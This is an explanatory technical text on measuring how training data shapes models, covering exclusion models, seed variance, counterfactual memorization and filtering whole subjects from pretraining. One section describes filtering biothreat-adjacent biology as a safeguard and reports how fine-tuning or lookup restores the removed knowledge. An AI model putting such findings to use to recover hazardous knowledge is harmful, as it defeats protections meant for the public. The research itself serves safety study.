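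If the scores had fallen only because the models had less text, they should all have fallen by similar amounts. As a further control, Dai and colleagues removed equally many random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the selected sentences lowered scores by a median of about 12 points more than removing the random ones, and the drop was larger for every point of grammar in all five models. But the effects were specific partly because the sentences were chosen for their effect on one point of grammar. Removing a task defined by its subject, such as dogs, might have much broader effects.

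### When training on a task does harm

A negative difference means the exclusion model did better on the test than the main model. Small negative values can easily arise by chance. If a negative difference persists in repeated runs, training on the task has interfered with something the model needs for the test.

Interference is easier to explain on the tests of other tasks than on the excluded task's own test. While the main model trains on trifles and garbage trucks, it may alter features that it needs for an earlier task. The exclusion model skips that training and keeps those features. For the difference to be negative on the excluded task's own test, later training would have to leave the main model worse at the task than if it had never learned it.

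The amount of interference depends on how similar the tasks are. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for two tasks and a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A small case with two weights and one training example per task shows the mechanism. The first example is $(1, 0)$ and the second is $(c, s)$, both of length 1, and the correct answer for each is 1. The number $c$ measures how similar the examples are, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they are identical.

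1. The model starts with weights $(0, 0)$. Training on the first example changes them to $(1, 0)$, which gives the correct answer of 1.
2. For the second example, these weights give $c$, which is too low by $1-c$.
3. Training on the second example moves the weights in its direction until the answer is right. The new weights are $(1 + c(1-c),\; s(1-c))$.
4. For the first example, the model now answers $1 + c(1-c)$, so its squared error is $c^2(1-c)^2$.

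The error is zero when the examples are identical, because the model has nothing new to learn. It is also zero when they are at right angles, because the model then changes only a weight that the first example doesn't use. The error is largest halfway between these cases, at 0.0625 when $c = 0.5$.

The model saved after step 1 is also the exclusion model for the second task, and it makes no errors on the first task. The second task therefore has a negative exclusion difference on the first task's test whenever $c$ is between 0 and 1.

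The first task still has a positive difference on its own test. A model trained only on the second example ends with weights $(c, s)$, and its squared error on the first example is $(1-c)^2$. At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for the model trained on both. At $c = 0.9$ the errors are 0.01 and 0.0081, so the two models are almost equally good, because the tasks are so similar that the first is nearly redundant.

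Goldfarb and colleagues analysed models with any number of weights. Their second task has the same answers as the first, but its inputs are rotated in a randomly chosen share $\alpha$ of the possible directions. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means less similar tasks. They derived the average error on the first task after training on the second, for the least favourable data and on a standardized scale. When the model has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, this error is

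$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

which is again largest, at 0.0625, for tasks of intermediate similarity. When the model has no weights to spare, the error is $2\alpha$, so the least similar tasks do the most damage. At $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the error is 0.0081 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that intermediate similarity was always the worst, and Goldfarb and colleagues showed that this depends on the size of the model.

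The same pattern appeared in a neural network trained on images with rearranged pixels. Photographs of trifles and buses differ in much more complicated ways, so nobody can use the formula to predict the sign of a particular difference on real tasks. The formula does suggest that a researcher could find interference in a small network and none in a larger one trained on the same tasks.

Bashyam and colleagues looked for helpful and harmful tasks by training networks on 5,000 random sequences of their brain-scan tasks. In these sequences, each network also receives the features learned on the tasks before it. For each pair of tasks, they calculated a Donor Score:

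$$\mathrm{DonorScore}(d, r) = \mathrm{avg}\bigl[P(r \mid s) : d \in s\bigr] - \mathrm{avg}\bigl[P(r \mid s) : d \notin s\bigr]$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the improvement on task $r$ after training on sequence $s$, compared with training on $r$ alone. The Donor Score of task $d$ is the average improvement in sequences that include $d$ minus the average in those that don't. Like a Shapley value, it averages a task's contribution over many combinations of other tasks, but Donor Scores don't add up to the total improvement as Shapley values do.

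Predicting age helped with all 16 other tasks. Two tasks had mostly negative scores: predicting whether a person had smoked, and predicting the level of tau, a protein linked to brain damage, in the fluid around the brain. Bashyam and colleagues suggest that both tasks added noise, because smoking leaves only weak traces in this kind of scan and the tau task had too little data (fewer than 1,700 scans).

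A negative Donor Score is weaker evidence of harm than a negative exclusion difference. When a sequence of six tasks doesn't include the smoking task, another task takes its place, so the score can be negative just because the smoking task helps less than the average replacement. To find out whether it does harm, a researcher would have to compare each sequence that includes it with the same sequence with that task removed.

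### Facts that no training text states

A small difference on a question of fact may mean that the exclusion model inferred the answer from other texts that together imply it. This differs from accidental leakage, where a copy of the removed text remains somewhere in the training data.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could recover censored knowledge by piecing together hints from different training documents. They further trained existing models on data that contained only partial clues, rather than removing facts from the original training text. After training on the results of individual coin flips, models could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers $x$ and $f(x)$ could write out the rule, such as adding 14, and apply it in reverse. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning,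 because the evidence is spread over the training data and none of it appears in the prompt.

Suppose a training set contains a thousand flips of a coin and one sentence stating that the coin favours heads. A researcher removes the sentence and finds an exclusion difference of zero. The sentence therefore added nothing measurable, but the exclusion model may have learned about the bias from the flips. Removing any single flip would also make no difference, although removing the sentence and all the flips might leave the model with no knowledge of the bias. A researcher can check whether the exclusion model lacks a piece of knowledge by comparing its own score with chance.

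Treutlein and colleagues also found this kind of inference unreliable, especially when smaller models have to learn complex structures. Their models had already learned about coins and arithmetic in pretraining, so the experiments don't show how much a model could reconstruct if its training had left out a whole subject.

Later work found that models can make similar inferences about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to choose the riskier of two options. In some circumstances, the models could then describe themselves as risky, although they had only been trained to make the choices.

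*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models learn more from sources that other training data have shown to be reliable. This would be a form of synergy. If a researcher removes the documents that confirm a source's claims, the model may also learn less from the source's other claims, and the exclusion difference will include that effect.

The experiments on grammar come closer to removing knowledge from a model's original training, because the models learned from scratch. Dai and colleagues built on work by Patil and colleagues, who had removed all the sentences that contained a given construction and found that models could still learn it, generally with only modest losses. For five points of grammar, Dai and colleagues found that removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction did less damage than removing the 60,000 most helpful sentences that did not. One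 likely reason is that many other sentences with the construction remained in the training text.

The helpful sentences often shared part of the construction's structure. They met at least part of its definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of comparable random sentences. Sharing words with the test sentences mattered much less. But Dai and colleagues cite studies in which language models generalized only weakly from indirect evidence or failed to learn some constructions from it.

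## Random variation and the number of models needed

The exclusion difference compares the scores of two training runs, but even two runs on the same data would score slightly differently. Before attributing a difference to the missing task, a researcher has to know how large it could be by chance.

### Where the variation comes from

The seed, the number that starts the training program's sequence of random numbers, determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the random changes to each image. In Hess and colleagues' experiments, it also determined the division into tasks, so their standard errors include differences between tasks as well as between runs.

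To separate the sources, researchers vary one and fix the others. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this for a language model with 300 million weights, with five runs per condition, and *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports it for an image generator. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, with its share of the top row in brackets:

| What varied | Language model (loss) | Image generator (quality score) |
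|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0082 | 0.438 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 (93%) | 0.294 (67%) |
| Data order only | 0.0072 (88%) | 0.221 (51%) |
| Noise added during training only | – | 0.336 (77%) |

If the sources acted separately, the squares of their shares would add up to 100%, but they add up to about 163% for the language model and 129% for the image generator. The shares overlap because any one source can by itself make a run diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although the effect shrank rapidly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen had earlier changed a single bit in a network's starting weights and found as much disagreement as between unrelated runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced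 this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

In language models, random variation between training runs can be as large as the effects that researchers want to study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed. The test had 1,000 questions, which implies an error of ±3.4 points from the choice of questions, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. The variation also depends heavily on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports significant variation across five seeds on many language tasks but very little on some others, possibly because those have larger datasets. For models trained from scratch, *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, so researchers can study the variation without training their own models.

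Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared this noise with the effect of changing the data. They trained models on random subsets of a dataset, several times per subset, and divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance between the subsets' average results. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The seed therefore affected the image classifier more than the choice of subset did, while the reverse was true for both language models. However, these subsets differed in many examples at once, and removing a single document would have a much smaller effect.

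### What pairing removes

Pairing means giving the main model and the exclusion model as many of the same random choices as possible. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f - f^{-j}) = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(f^{-j}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, f^{-j})$$

where $f$ and $f^{-j}$ stand for the two scores. Anything that raises or lowers both scores together increases the covariance and so reduces the noise. If a random division produces an easy sixth task, for example, both models score well on it and the difference is largely unaffected.

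*LoRIF* (2026) paired runs very closely when removing single training examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained GPT2-small once on all the data and 50 times with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights, data order and batches of eight examples. Removing an example left its batch with seven, so no later example moved to a different batch.

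Pairing becomes less effective as the two runs diverge. In the language-model measurements above, fixing the starting weights reduced the variance by only about 23%. Branching prevents divergence before the task, but the main model then trains on the sixth task for about 1,000 steps, and 13 more tasks follow, so much of the noise may have returned by the end of the stream. The results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that pairs that separate later stay closer, although their disturbances were tiny compared with skipping a whole task. A researcher can measure the remaining noise by training twice from the same saved copy, including the task both times and changing only the seed.

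Even paired differences can change sign from one seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-weight language models trained with and without a first phase on artificial sequences, using three seeds for each. For each category of downstream task, the first phase changed the score in the same direction in every seed. But on a grammar test, the paired difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one pair could have concluded either that the first phase slightly harmed grammar or that it helped.

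### Nine small positive differences

The final differences Hess and colleagues measured range from 0.001 to 0.023 and average 0.010, and most of their standard errors are close to 0.01. With five runs, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% significance test. None of the nine tasks has a difference that large. The closest is the third task, at 2.0 standard errors (0.008 ± 0.004). Hess and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about whether a small difference remains.

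But all nine differences are positive. If the differences were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all nine being positive would be $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512.

The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same five main models. Suppose that skipping a task makes no lasting difference, and that some networks score higher than others on every test by chance. The main model then has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring higher than all nine exclusion models, which would make all nine differences positive. Averaging over five runs doesn't change this, because each exclusion average is still compared with the same main average. Vary and colleagues note the same problem in their own experiments, where the errors are correlated because the answers to all the test questions come from a single training run.

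The 1 in 10 figure is a worst case, because a network that is lucky on one test may not be lucky on another. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. With shorter training, however, scores on the two halves were strongly correlated. Networks also differed in real quality when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. A network tested on trifles after long training on other things may be closer to this last case.

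The average of the nine differences has the same weakness. If their errors were independent, the average of 0.010 would have a standard error of about 0.0035 and would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If half of each difference's variance comes from the shared main models, the standard error is about 0.007, and the evidence is weak. A researcher with the results of the individual runs could avoid guessing how much of the variance is shared by averaging the nine differences within each run and treating the five averages as the data.

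Even a real difference could partly reflect the main models' longer training, which might account for about 0.003 of it.

### How many runs would settle it

A researcher can estimate in advance how many runs would be enough. Take a standard error of 0.012 from five runs, as for the fifth and ninth tasks. The standard deviation of a single paired difference is then $0.012 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.027$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5% level, the number of runs must be about

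$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is that standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, both under a normal approximation. For $d = 0.01$, the result is about 57 runs, each with a main model and an exclusion model. Five runs would detect such a difference only about 13% of the time. For the sixth task alone, 57 branched pairs would take 1,824 task trainings, compared with 160 for five. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take four times as many.

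The estimate of 57 runs is uncertain, because five runs give only a rough idea of how much the differences vary. Across the usual 95% interval for the standard deviation, the number of runs needed ranges from about 20 to over 450.

More test images might help as much as more runs. Jordan found that fully trained networks made nearly independent errors. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks gets image $i$ wrong, the standard deviation of the score on $n$ images is then

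$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

For his CIFAR-10 networks, this formula predicted 0.145 points, and the true figure was 0.149. The sixth task has 500 test images, and both models classify about 77% of them correctly. Independent errors alone could produce a standard error of up to 0.012 for the average difference over five runs, which is as large as most of the reported standard errors. Using four times as many test images would halve this part of the noise without training the two models further.

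This would not help where runs differ in real quality. Independent errors can't make scores vary more between runs than the choice of test questions does, so the language model whose scores varied twice as much must have been better in some runs than in others. Only more runs or closer pairing can reduce that kind of noise.

### One set of models for every example

Single training examples are much harder to study than tasks, because each has a smaller effect and there are so many of them. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that noise from the initial weights and batch composition often dominates estimates of a single example's effect. *f-INE* (2025) illustrates how sensitive such estimates are with two training runs that differ only in the order of two images of handwritten digits.

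Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted to find out which images a classifier gets right only because it trained on them. For a training set $S$ and an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they define memorization as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $h$ is a network it produces, and $S \setminus i$ is the training set without image $i$. This is an exclusion difference in output accuracy, averaged over random seeds and tested on the removed image. All the networks have the same output classes, so a network trained without the image still has a suitable last layer.

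To estimate this value for one image with a standard deviation of 0.1, a researcher would have to train roughly $1/0.1^2 = 100$ networks without it. For 50,000 images, that makes millions of networks. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by letting every network serve as an exclusion model for many images at once:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, such as 70% of it.
2. Train a network on the subset.
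3. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets.
4. For each image, calculate the accuracy on it among the networks that trained on it and among those that did not.
5. Subtract the accuracy of the networks that did not train on it from that of the networks that did.

An invented example with four images, A to D, and six networks shows how this works:

| Network | Trained on | Correct on A | Correct on B |
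|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A and C | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A and D | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | B and C | No | Yes |
| 5 | B and D | No | Yes |
| 6 | C and D | No | Yes |

Networks 1, 2 and 3 trained on A and got it right, while the other three got it wrong, so A's memorization is 1. Networks 1, 4 and 5 trained on B, but all six networks got it right, so B's memorization is 0. The same six networks also provide estimates for C and D.

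Feldman and Zhang prove that with $t$ networks, the average squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the share of the data in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. They trained 4,000 networks on 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, for which the formula limits the typical error to about 0.035. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so a larger dataset does not need more networks for the same precision.

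On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization score of at least 0.25. On ImageNet, with 2,000 trained networks, about 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the memorized 32% from ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images, so memorizing them had been useful.

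Feldman and Zhang also use the same networks to measure how much a training image helps with a test image, which they call influence. They calculate it by replacing $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the probabilities with a test image and its label. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. Leaving out those training images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop on the whole test set.

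Selecting the largest of so many noisy estimates tends to include some that are large by chance. To check for this, Feldman and Zhang made the selection twice, with 2,000 different networks each time. The two selections contained 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each also appeared in the other.

They also tried a method that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the images, froze its representation, and trained only a new last layer on each subset. With this method, only 38 images had a memorization score of at least 0.25. The frozen representation placed memorized images close to others of their class, so a last layer could classify such an image without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the representation.

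### The same method with text

Chiyuan Zhang and a new group of co-authors then applied the method to language models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ directly in terms of random subsets $S$ of the training data:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr]$$

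$M$ is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three text collections, 400 models with 112 million weights were each trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

The most memorized documents were unusual in form, such as text in capital letters, tables, and pages in several languages. News reports of particular events often came next. Documents written from a template scored low. For example, an article in capitals about employment discrimination scored 0.65, while one of many near-identical notices about stock options scored 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, memorization fell as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39).

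The average counterfactual memorization across all documents should roughly equal the gap between a model's accuracy on its training text and its accuracy on unseen text. In the news collection, these accuracies were 47.6% and 31.1%, a gap of 0.165, so a value of 0.15 is ordinary there. The gap was large partly because the models went through their training text 60 times. Larger language models usually make far fewer passes, so their values could be quite different.

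Zhang and colleagues tested how many models they needed by dividing their 400 models into separate groups and using each group to rank the documents by memorization. Rankings from small groups were unstable. With 96 models per group, the rankings already agreed closely, and larger groups added little. This agreement shows only that the order of the documents is reliable; the exact value for a single document is less certain.

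### What the random subsets leave out

When examples share models, each reference model lacks much more than the example in question. In the experiments on text, a model that had not trained on a given document had also not trained on about three quarters of the others. The models that had trained on the document were missing the same share of the others, so the comparison is fair, but it measures what the document adds to a quarter of the collection. With the full collection, other documents could supply more of the same knowledge.

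Duplicates, for example, hide much less of an article's contribution. If an article has one near-identical copy, about 75% of the models trained without the article also lack the copy, so the article still looks largely memorized. If it has five copies, about 24% of these models lack all of them.

Training on larger subsets is closer to removing a single example from the full dataset, but it leaves fewer models trained without each example. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70% of the data as a compromise. Their CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on all the data. They also note that with subsets of half the data, the result is close to the Shapley value.

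A researcher could also use random subsets of whole tasks. Training 20 networks, each on a random half of the 19 tasks, takes about 190 task trainings, as many as one main run with a branched exclusion model for every task. For each task, about ten networks would have trained on it and about ten would not, instead of one of each. The estimates would vary less, unless the results depended heavily on which other tasks each network had trained on. But they would describe what a task adds to a stream half as long, where fewer other tasks can replace it.

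### A single pair trained on complementary halves

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduced the method to two models. They wanted to know whether a fine-tuned language model had memorized private details, such as a phone number in a student's essay. They divided the documents at random into two halves and trained one model on each, with the same settings. For a text $x$ from the first model's half, their measure is

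$$\mathrm{TRA}(x) = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{t \in J}\bigl[\log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

where $J$ contains the positions of the private tokens, $p_\theta$ is the probability given by the model that trained on the text, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability given by the other model. They call it the target reference advantage. Each model serves as the reference for the other's half, so two models provide a value for every text.

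Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased. When a random split puts $x$ in the first half, that half is a random half of the data containing $x$, and the other is a random half without it. For subsets of half the data, counterfactual memorization is defined using these same two kinds of subset. The average of the estimate over all possible splits and seeds is therefore the counterfactual memorization of the text, measured in log-probability.

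An estimate from a single pair of models is noisy because it depends on one split and two training runs. If an article has one near-identical copy, a random split puts both in the same half about half the time. The reference model then lacks both, and the estimate is high. When the copy is in the other half, the reference model has trained on it, and the estimate is close to zero. The average over many splits is correct, and it is far from the estimate that any single split gives.

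If models vary equally in both designs, the standard error for a single text is about 12 times as large with one pair of models as with 100 models that trained on the text and 300 that did not. Matching the precision of the larger design would take about 150 random splits with two models each, or 300 models.

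## Removing a whole subject from a language model's training data

Random subsets work for single documents, but a subject such as medicine is spread over millions of pages, and a random half of the data would still contain about half of it. To find out what a language model learned from a subject, a researcher has to remove all the text about it and pretrain an exclusion model (train it from scratch) on the remaining text. This takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Each took about five days on 128 graphics processors, so they trained only one model for each version of the data.

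### The filter defines the task

In the image experiments, every photograph had a label, so leaving out Salukis was easy. Nobody has labelled the web by subject, so researchers have to use a program to filter the text. The exclusion model is trained without whatever this filter removes, which may differ from what the researchers meant to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology that could serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. They had a language model list 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms. Their weak filter sends these documents to a small classifier and removes only those that score above a threshold.

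A filter can make two kinds of error:

- A *false negative* is a document on the subject that stays in the data, which makes the exclusion difference too small.
- A *false positive* is a document on something else that the filter removes. The exclusion model loses other useful knowledge with it, which can make the difference too large and lower scores on other subjects.

On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The second figure is probably much lower in the real training data, where documents on the subject are rarer. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%. By the classifier's 0.5 cutoff, about one in nine of the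 documents the strong filter removed was on the subject.

They deliberately removed too much text rather than too little. That makes sense for a safeguard, but it makes the subject's contribution harder to measure, because the exclusion model's training data also lacks a lot of other text, much of it probably ordinary biology.

Researchers also have some choice in where to draw a subject's boundaries. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. Different boundaries would give a different exclusion difference for the same collection of text.

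Their results also show that it matters a lot whether the filter removes documents or tokens. Only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in these were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still left scattered medical passages in many of the remaining documents.

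To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. Even a perfect filter would leave text from which a model could infer some of the removed facts.

### Knowledge related to biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained their main model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific text and more questions and answers. The exclusion models had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering left less text, so the exclusion models trained on a little of it twice.

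The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together.

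The next table compares the main model with two exclusion models. One was trained with the strong filter throughout, and the other was switched to the weak filter for the last 50 billion tokens. The last four rows give results on tests of general knowledge and language.

| Test | Main model | Strong filter | Strong, then weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
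| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the strong filter, the exclusion difference is 7.6 points with the answer options shown and 11.9 points without them. The exclusion model scores no better than guessing without the options, so it has hardly any of the knowledge that version measures. It still scores 10 points above chance when the options are shown, though some of this may come from shortcuts the researchers did not manage to exclude.

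Shortcuts can also add to the difference in scores. On the 405 questions that the researchers left out, the main model scored 73.3% and the model with the strong filter scored 49.1%, a much larger gap than on the other questions. Some knowledge of the subject evidently makes it easier to pick out the right answer without seeing the question.

O'Brien and colleagues ran each setting only once, but their four combinations of the strong and weak filters give a rough idea of the random variation. The four exclusion models scored within 3 points of each other on both versions of WMDP-Bio, and the main model scored at least 6 points above all of them, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The LAMBADA scores are less stable, so a difference of a few points on that test means little. They range from 47.3% to 54.1% among the exclusion models, and the main model scored 47.1% in one of the paper's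 evaluations and 51.9% in another.

The filter might also have removed material that gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on almost 100,000 more questions, after filtering out those on the removed subject. Both scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap stayed at just under 10 points.

Another experiment raised doubts about what the test measures. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on the subject so that their content was wrong, and added these papers to the last phase of training. The exclusion models' scores often went up, even though the papers should not have taught them any correct facts. The researchers suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models use shortcuts. Part of the original difference in scores may therefore come from familiarity with the subject's language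 rather than knowledge of its facts.

Finally, they wrote 1,000 new questions based on paper abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the main model did well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still find the answer in a technical text. A researcher who let the models look things up would therefore find a much smaller exclusion difference. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues warn that filtering offers little protection when a model can search for the missing information.

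### Turning a gap in loss into a compute ratio

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, on educational web pages. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with models trained without medical documents or without medical tokens. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in subjects far from medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers as correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

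The researchers also measured each model's loss on medical research articles. A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into a ratio of training compute:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and record each one's training compute and its loss on medical text.
2. Plot loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line.
3. Train a filtered model with compute $C$ and measure its loss on the same text.
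4. Read off the line how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
5. Divide $C$ by this amount.

With about 1/7,000 of the training compute, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. It would need about 1/30 of the compute to match the largest model trained with document removal.

These ratios can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 1/84 of the weights, or 22 million. With 1/30 of the compute, it would have about 330 million.

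A model with 22 million weights is smaller than any in the series. The smallest has 61 million and used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the line beyond the measured models, and is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The ratio is so large because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. On the straight line, loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a small number. If the main model and the exclusion model use the same compute and the ratio is $R$, their losses are related by

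$$\frac{L_{\text{exclusion}}}{L_{\text{main}}} = R^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05. The ratios for different gaps in loss are then:

| Exclusion model's loss is higher by | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 19% | about 30 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 56% | about 7,000 |

A loss 56% above the main model's, instead of 19%, gives a ratio more than 200 times as large. The ratio is also sensitive to the slope of the line. With the same 56% gap, an $\alpha$ of 0.06 would give a ratio of about 1,600.

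The same gap can look modest in test scores. If accuracy on an exam rises by 3 points each time compute increases tenfold, a compute ratio of 7,000 corresponds to 11.5 points. And an exclusion model can't score much below chance on a multiple-choice test, so if the main model scores 35% on a test with four options per question, the difference can't be much more than 10 points.

The ratio grew with model size, and Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective at larger scales. The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell with more compute, though more slowly than the main model's, so the growing ratio doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less about medicine. If their loss had not fallen at all, ten times the compute would have multiplied the ratio by ten with no change in what the filtered models knew.

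Loss also exaggerates the effect of filtering tokens. A model that was never trained to predict the word "catheter" will give that word a low probability even when it can tell from context that the sentence is about a medical device. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours one of their token methods, so they added the exams and free answers.

Linear probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well from the filtered models' representations as from the main model's, and the small gap shrank with model size. But in the 61-million-weight models, token filtering made probes much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models may represent all unfamiliar text in a similar way, which is enough to recognize medicine but not to distinguish its branches. Whether a probe detects the effect of removing a subject therefore depends on how fine a distinction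 it has to make.

### How quickly the gap closes

To test how much training it takes to replace the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the models substantially resisted relearning throughout. Models that had learned the subject and then had the knowledge suppressed lost their resistance more than ten times sooner. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text also quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Like Lee and colleagues' experiments on relearning speed, these results suggest that the suppressed models still had the knowledge and the filtered models did not.

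The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models had trained on before, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge isn't very much. The gap lasted through that much further training, but it may not be permanent.

Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text each filtered model needed to match the main model's loss. Their figures imply that the largest model needed about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document removal. The compute ratios for the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200, so they are a poor guide to how much further training would restore a subject.

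In a newer experiment, the gap between the models narrowed much faster. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that trained without text about the programming language Rust. After 15,000 steps, 17.6% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for the main model. Both models then trained on the same 500 million tokens of unfiltered text. Afterwards, 37.4% of the first model's programs compiled, compared with 41.1% for the main model, so the gap shrank from 27 points to less than 4.

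The paper's counts imply that only about 1.1 million of the 500 million tokens of new text were about Rust. To reach each of three levels of accuracy on Rust documents, the exclusion model needed only 13–28% as many Rust tokens as the main model. Its other training had evidently prepared it well to learn Rust. These counts include 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had missed.

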